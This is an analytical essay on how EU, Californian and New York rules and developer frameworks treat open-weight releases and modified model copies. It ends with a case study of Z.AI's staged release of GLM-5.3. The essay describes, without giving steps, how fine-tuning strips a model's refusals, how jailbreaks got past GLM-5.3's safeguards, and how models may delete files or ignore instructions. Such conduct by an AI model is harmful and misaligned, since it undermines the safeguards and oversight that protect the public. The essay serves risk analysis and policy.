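The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Providers that release models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the models pose systemic risk.

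The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code applies to both open and closed models. Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. It also lists a model's release strategy and how easily people can remove its guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk.

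Signatories give the authorities a report on each model and have to keep it current. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets European and Californian law, states that OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, riskier uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident.

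Publishing the weights of a model whose safety rests on classifiers would clearly undermine the basis for its safety, even though this is not among the examples. So the European rule can apply when a developer changes how a model is released, as well as when it changes the model itself. The rule works best if the developer has written down its assumptions about access. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, and an obvious one would be users gaining access to the model other than through its API.

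OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A routine check that looked only at capabilities would miss a change in access, so the general rule has to cover such changes.

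Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027. The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available there for the first time, so an older model would probably keep the 2027 deadline even if its provider published the weights later.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion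 in damage.

The law covers open releases, because deploying a model includes making it available to others to modify or copy. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that customers have already used through an API for a year, the model is neither new nor modified, so on the most natural reading the developer does not have to produce a new report.

SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must explain how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model and how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. They must then follow what they have published, so the strength of the protection depends on how they word it.

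For California's purposes, OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. But the document does not define a substantial modification, and it omits the Preparedness Framework's language on fine-tuning and releasing weights. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. However, California may be unable to enforce that framework's language on access, which is the company's clearest commitment on the subject.

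New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. Like that law, it applies to the few companies that train the largest models and not to people who modify them cheaply.

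### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the AI Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so they can add to the original provider's documentation without repeating it.

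Below that threshold, someone who modifies a model does not count as a provider. The original provider must still consider, before release, that people might remove the guardrails, but nobody has a provider's duties for the modified copy.

Under California's SB 53, a modified copy of a frontier model can itself count as a frontier model, because the computing used for the original counts toward the threshold. The person who modified it has no duties under the law unless they have used, or plan to use, enough computing to meet that threshold themselves. The original developer has to report on substantial modifications it makes, but not on those made by others.

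| Regime | A changed model | A changed release | Someone else's modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Update the report if the case for accepting the risk is undermined | The same rule should apply, though OpenAI's examples do not mention it | The modifier, if they used over a third of the original computing; otherwise nobody for that copy |
| SB 53 | New report for a substantial modification | No new report if the model is unchanged; the developer's own framework may require a review | Nobody, unless the modifier trains at frontier scale |
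| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |

Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the customer chooses the data while the developer trains and runs the copy. The Commission treats later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A customer's fine-tuning job is not really done on the provider's behalf, yet only the provider can test the copy or shut it down. The company frameworks don't settle the question either. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance in the United States, but it does not mention customers' tuned copies.

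A developer can also try to control modified copies through its licence, but this is weak protection against anyone who means harm. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

### What falls between the rules

The compute thresholds are far too high to cover the removal of refusals. For the trillion-parameter model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a threshold of one third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly eleven million times the compute needed to remove the refusals.

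Restoring knowledge that a developer had filtered out takes more training, but still far too little to reach the European thresholds. If a trillion-parameter model needed the same 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, training would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the lower threshold, which applies to modifiers who don't know how much computing the original model took.

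Rules triggered by a new or more capable model leave a different gap. Suppose a developer assessed a model in 2025, sold access to it through an API with classifiers, and now wants to publish the weights because newer models have replaced it. The weights are the same and the model is no more capable, so Google DeepMind's reassessment rule does not apply and SB 53 does not require a new transparency report. Google DeepMind's deployment review would still apply if the model had reached a danger level. OpenAI's framework and the EU Code should both lead to a new assessment, but only if the developer recognises that its earlier reasoning no longer holds.

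The two gaps can combine. A developer can publish an old model's weights without a new report, and someone else can then remove the model's safeguards for a few dollars and repost it. Neither step reaches the threshold that would require anyone to assess the result, even though the public can now use a model that the developer never judged safe without its classifiers.

### Why lawmakers and developers chose these triggers

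The amount of computing used is fairly easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, and it separates a handful of large companies from everyone else. The Commission presented its one-third rule as an indicator of whether a modification had significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Like the computing limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the rule is a useful indicator of gains in capability but not of the loss of a safeguard.

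The thresholds also protect small users, such as a clinic that tunes an open model on its own letters and could not write the kind of safety report the EU expects from OpenAI. Anthropic likewise wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models so that a developer need not write a new one for each release. However, an analysis of a family of hosted models should not extend to one whose weights are about to become public.

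Google DeepMind defends its flexible rules as a way of balancing safety with innovation. It also argues that some protections do society little good unless every company with similarly capable models adopts them.

California nearly adopted a different rule in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have closed much of the gap, but open-model developers objected that they could not take responsibility for what strangers did with their models. The governor vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their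 uses were.

Lowering the computing threshold enough to cover the removal of refusals would not work well either. Ordinary fine-tuning uses about as much computing, so the clinic with its letters would become a regulated provider. The anonymous accounts that deliberately post models with their refusals removed would probably ignore the law.

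## How can a developer rebuild the argument before widening access?

Before widening access, a developer can find the claims that would no longer hold under the new access, replace each one, and test the replacements. Outside rules often don't require this when the model hasn't changed, so the developer usually has to start it on its own. Some models will pass every stage except the last, which is releasing the weights publicly.

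### A procedure in six steps

1. The developer lists every claim in the safety case that depends on who can do what to the model. The list includes unstated claims, such as the assumption that the red team attacked the same copy that customers use.
2. It marks each claim that a user with the new access could make false. The old evidence for that claim no longer counts, even if no user has made it false yet.
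3. It chooses a replacement for each marked claim and writes down what test result would show that the replacement fails. If customers can train refusals away, for example, classifiers and bans may do the work instead. Once the weights are public, the replacement has to work without a host.
4. It gathers evidence at the new level of access. Testers get a fine-tuning account if customers will have one, and the weights if anyone outside the company will hold them.
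5. It sets a wider safety margin if it can't undo the step.
6. It compares the results with what it wrote down in step 3 and decides.

Before testing, a developer can write down which results would count as failing. This matters because a developer that has already announced a launch will be tempted to justify a bad score.

The margin in step 5 depends on how long a mistake would last. Suppose a developer wrongly judges a model harmless, and the model causes one extra successful attack a year. If the developer hosts the model and corrects the mistake a month after launch, the mistake allows about 0.08 attacks. If the weights are public and attackers find the model useful for three years, it allows three attacks, or 36 times as many. A developer that would accept a 10% chance of being wrong about the hosted service should therefore accept only about 0.3% for the public release. Capability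 tests can rarely support that much confidence, so the developer has to treat the model as dangerous at a lower score.

### One assistant at four levels of access

In the earlier worked example, fifty people a year try to use the assistant for an attack, each of them needs 60 answers, and the developer will accept at most 0.1 extra successful attacks a year. The developer can stay within that limit only if no more than 4.4% of attackers keep trying long enough to get all 60 answers. Suppose, as one more invented number, that 4.4% would keep trying for 160 days.

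| Access | Claims dropped | New evidence needed | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only API | None | Red-team measurements of how long each harmful answer takes to get | Safeguards cost attackers less than 2.2 days per answer |
| Fine-tuning for vetted customers | The tested copy matches the copies in use; a red team that only sends prompts is a match for attackers; the developer controls the training data | Attacks by testers with fine-tuning accounts; a safety test of every copy; capability tests after training on specialist data | Stripped copies give three or more harmful answers before the host deletes them, or specialist training opens a new route to serious harm |
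| Weights held by three partners | Only the developer's own security matters; the developer can correct every copy itself | Break-in tests at each partner; a rehearsed shutdown; a safety argument for each partner's own use | Testers copy the weights out of a partner's network, or a partner can't shut the model down within a month |
| Public weights | Every claim that relies on classifiers, monitoring, bans or later correction | Worst-case fine-tuning; comparison with existing open models that have had the same training | The modified model helps with attacks in ways that existing open models don't |

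With a prompt-only API, an attack takes 30 days without safeguards, so the safeguards have to add at least 130 days over 60 answers, or about 2.2 days per answer. The red team measured 3 days per answer, so the API passes.

**Fine-tuning for vetted customers.** As before, an attacker needs 5 days to strip a copy's refusals, and the attack takes 180 days if the host deletes each copy after two answers. If the host deletes each copy after three answers, the attacker needs only 20 copies and the attack takes 130 days, which is too short. The developer therefore needs to know how many answers its testers get from each stripped copy before the host notices.

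Vetting allows the host to let through more answers per copy, even if the checks never identify an attacker. If a banned customer needs ten days to pass the checks under a new name, each copy takes the attacker 15 days in total, and the host can let through as many as seven answers before it deletes a copy.

**Weights held by three partners.** All the stages share one risk limit, so a fine-tuning service that only just passed would leave no room for the risk that a partner leaks the weights. Suppose instead that the host deletes stripped copies after a single answer. Fine-tuning is then slower for attackers than the ordinary API, and uplift stays at 0.04. A leak would raise uplift to 0.99, so the total chance of a leak has to stay below about 6%, or roughly 1% per partner per year for three partners over two years.

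Nobody can measure a 1% chance of theft. The developer can hire people to try to steal the weights, but if they fail, it still has to judge whether better-equipped thieves would succeed. Having fewer partners and an early end date would reduce the risk more reliably than another audit, provided that the partners delete their copies.

**Public weights.** The developer has to stop here with this assistant, because its uplift without safeguards is far over the limit and more testing of the safeguards can't change that. The developer could train a different model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and put it through the process. It could also wait until other companies have published equally capable models, and then argue that its own would add little. The partners' security and the developer's monitoring kept the risk low, and public release removes both, so success with the partners would not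 justify going ahead.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI, sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have stripped of refusals or trained to do harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some follow-up.
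- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** The model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If this comes to light only after publication, the response has to come from hosting platforms and others, because nobody can recall the weights.

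The invented assistant would be yellow at best. It is acceptable behind an API but not once someone has modified it.

The table is ambiguous about how a staged release of a yellow-zone model should end. The last stage is often public weights, and once the weights are public, the identity checks and filters that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. The safer reading is that staging gives the developer time to collect evidence, and that the developer publishes the weights only if the evidence shows the model is green. But a developer could also read the table as permission to publish a yellow model as long as the release is gradual.

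### Why the thresholds are lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open-weight models partly because these models lack the safeguards and access limits that reduce the risk from a hosted model.

Their other reason concerns who can use the model. They describe four groups: ordinary users who run other people's tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. A host can choose who gets access, but publishing the weights gives it to everyone. Because the strongest group can share its modified version with the rest, the developer has to judge the model by what that group could make it do.

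OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, use the same thresholds for hosted and open models. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI already includes fine-tuning in its tests if it plans to publish the weights. A developer that did this and also lowered its threshold would count some of the same risk twice. But a lower threshold still makes sense as protection against what the tests can't cover, such as better training methods discovered after release. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, but they think it could rise over time if the open-model community gets better at finding threats.

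### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so he was not neutral, but the delay does seem to have been new.

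Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. During that training, its cyber skills grew faster than Z.AI expected. It completed 105 of 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of attacking known flaws, within two hours. GLM-5.2 completed 29, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216.

This somewhat supports lower thresholds. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing that model as released would not have shown how much further training could add. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's training, but Tse and colleagues tell developers to plan for well-resourced actors, among others.

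Tse and colleagues place vetted security partners first in the order of access, ahead of broader access and the API. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the groups that worked with Z.AI. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.AI's paid coding service could also use the model on the day of the announcement. According to eWeek, Z.AI kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. So "partners first" describes the testing before launch and access to those exploit features better than it describes access to the model during the two weeks.

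The published results for GLM-5.3 are mostly about what the model can do. Working with security teams, the model found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.AI also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights.

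**When the weights followed.** Z.AI published them after two weeks of safety evaluation with the vetted partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

Z.AI's model card gives cyber scores and detailed test conditions, including time limits and which websites the model could reach. It doesn't give refusal rates, jailbreak results or scores after adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues don't say what the safety evaluations found, what result would have stopped the release or which zone the model was in. Readers of these documents can check that Z.AI followed a sequence, but not whether the model passed.

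The zones might not have settled the question anyway. Tse and colleagues want standardised tests for an open model that equals the best closed models, and the most intensive testing plus outside audits for one that exceeds them. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.6 on the CyberGym test) but well below it at exploiting them, so how much testing it needed depends on which benchmark is used.

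Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) soon reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result is not surprising, because CAISI had already called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in July.

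Stronger refusals would have made less difference than these figures suggest, because a skilled attacker with the weights could have trained them away. They would mainly have hindered people who can't retrain a model with 753 billion parameters. But a refusal test would have been easy to run during the two weeks, and Z.AI could have learned from it how little effort those people would need to get past the model's refusals.

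In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Z.AI had already released the weights, so it could not respond by withholding them. The model's download page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

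### What can a developer learn from a staged release?

Staging lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights, which is the purpose Casper and colleagues give for it. This works well for problems that users don't try to hide. Thousands of programmers using a model for ordinary work may reveal that it deletes files or ignores instructions, and security partners may find it is better at breaking into systems than the developer's own tests indicated.

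Monitored early access is a poor test for deliberate misuse. Someone who intends to strip a model's refusals has no reason to try it from a monitored account when the weights will be available in two weeks. The developer would see no misuse whether fifty such people were waiting or none, so a clean record is almost no evidence of how many there are. Vetting weakens the evidence further, because the developer chose the partners because they were unlikely to cause harm.

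Two weeks may also be too short to see an attempted attack finish. In the worked example, an attack takes 30 days even without safeguards, so nobody who started on launch day would have finished before the weights came out.

Misuse during a monitored stage is much more informative than its absence, which is a poor reason to go ahead with a release. If paying subscribers attempt attacks while the company is watching, people whom nobody is watching will probably attempt more, and the developer should halt the release.

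A developer can get better evidence from the partner stage by giving a few partners the weights, asking them to make the model as dangerous as they can, and publishing what they achieve. The partners would stand in for the people who will modify the model later. This is the worst-case fine-tuning test with outside testers, and it needs strict security because the partners would be producing the versions that the developer fears.

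### Does staging buy defenders enough time?

Someone who accepts all of this can still favour staging. Even if two quiet weeks reveal nothing about attackers, defenders can use the time to learn what the model can do and repair the flaws it finds. Z.AI's partners did find flaws, and a public ledger lets outsiders track how many the company has disclosed.

But repairs take longer than two weeks. Around the launch, Z.AI had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws, and the other 2,383 were under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). An embargo normally keeps a flaw secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. Some fixes may have been ready before the weights came out, but if many were not, anyone with enough hardware could then use the same model to look for the unfixed flaws.

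Most of the defenders' head start came from using a closed model before open models caught up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July, AISI estimated that the best open model trailed the closed ones in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A two-week delay adds roughly a tenth to that lead, which is worth having but is less than the lead has shrunk.

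A developer that delays releasing its weights to help defenders could tie the release to repairs instead of a date. Z.AI and its partners rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity, and the company could have waited until maintainers had fixed most of them. Waiting for repairs would make the delay longer and harder to predict, and it would protect people only until another company published an equally capable model.
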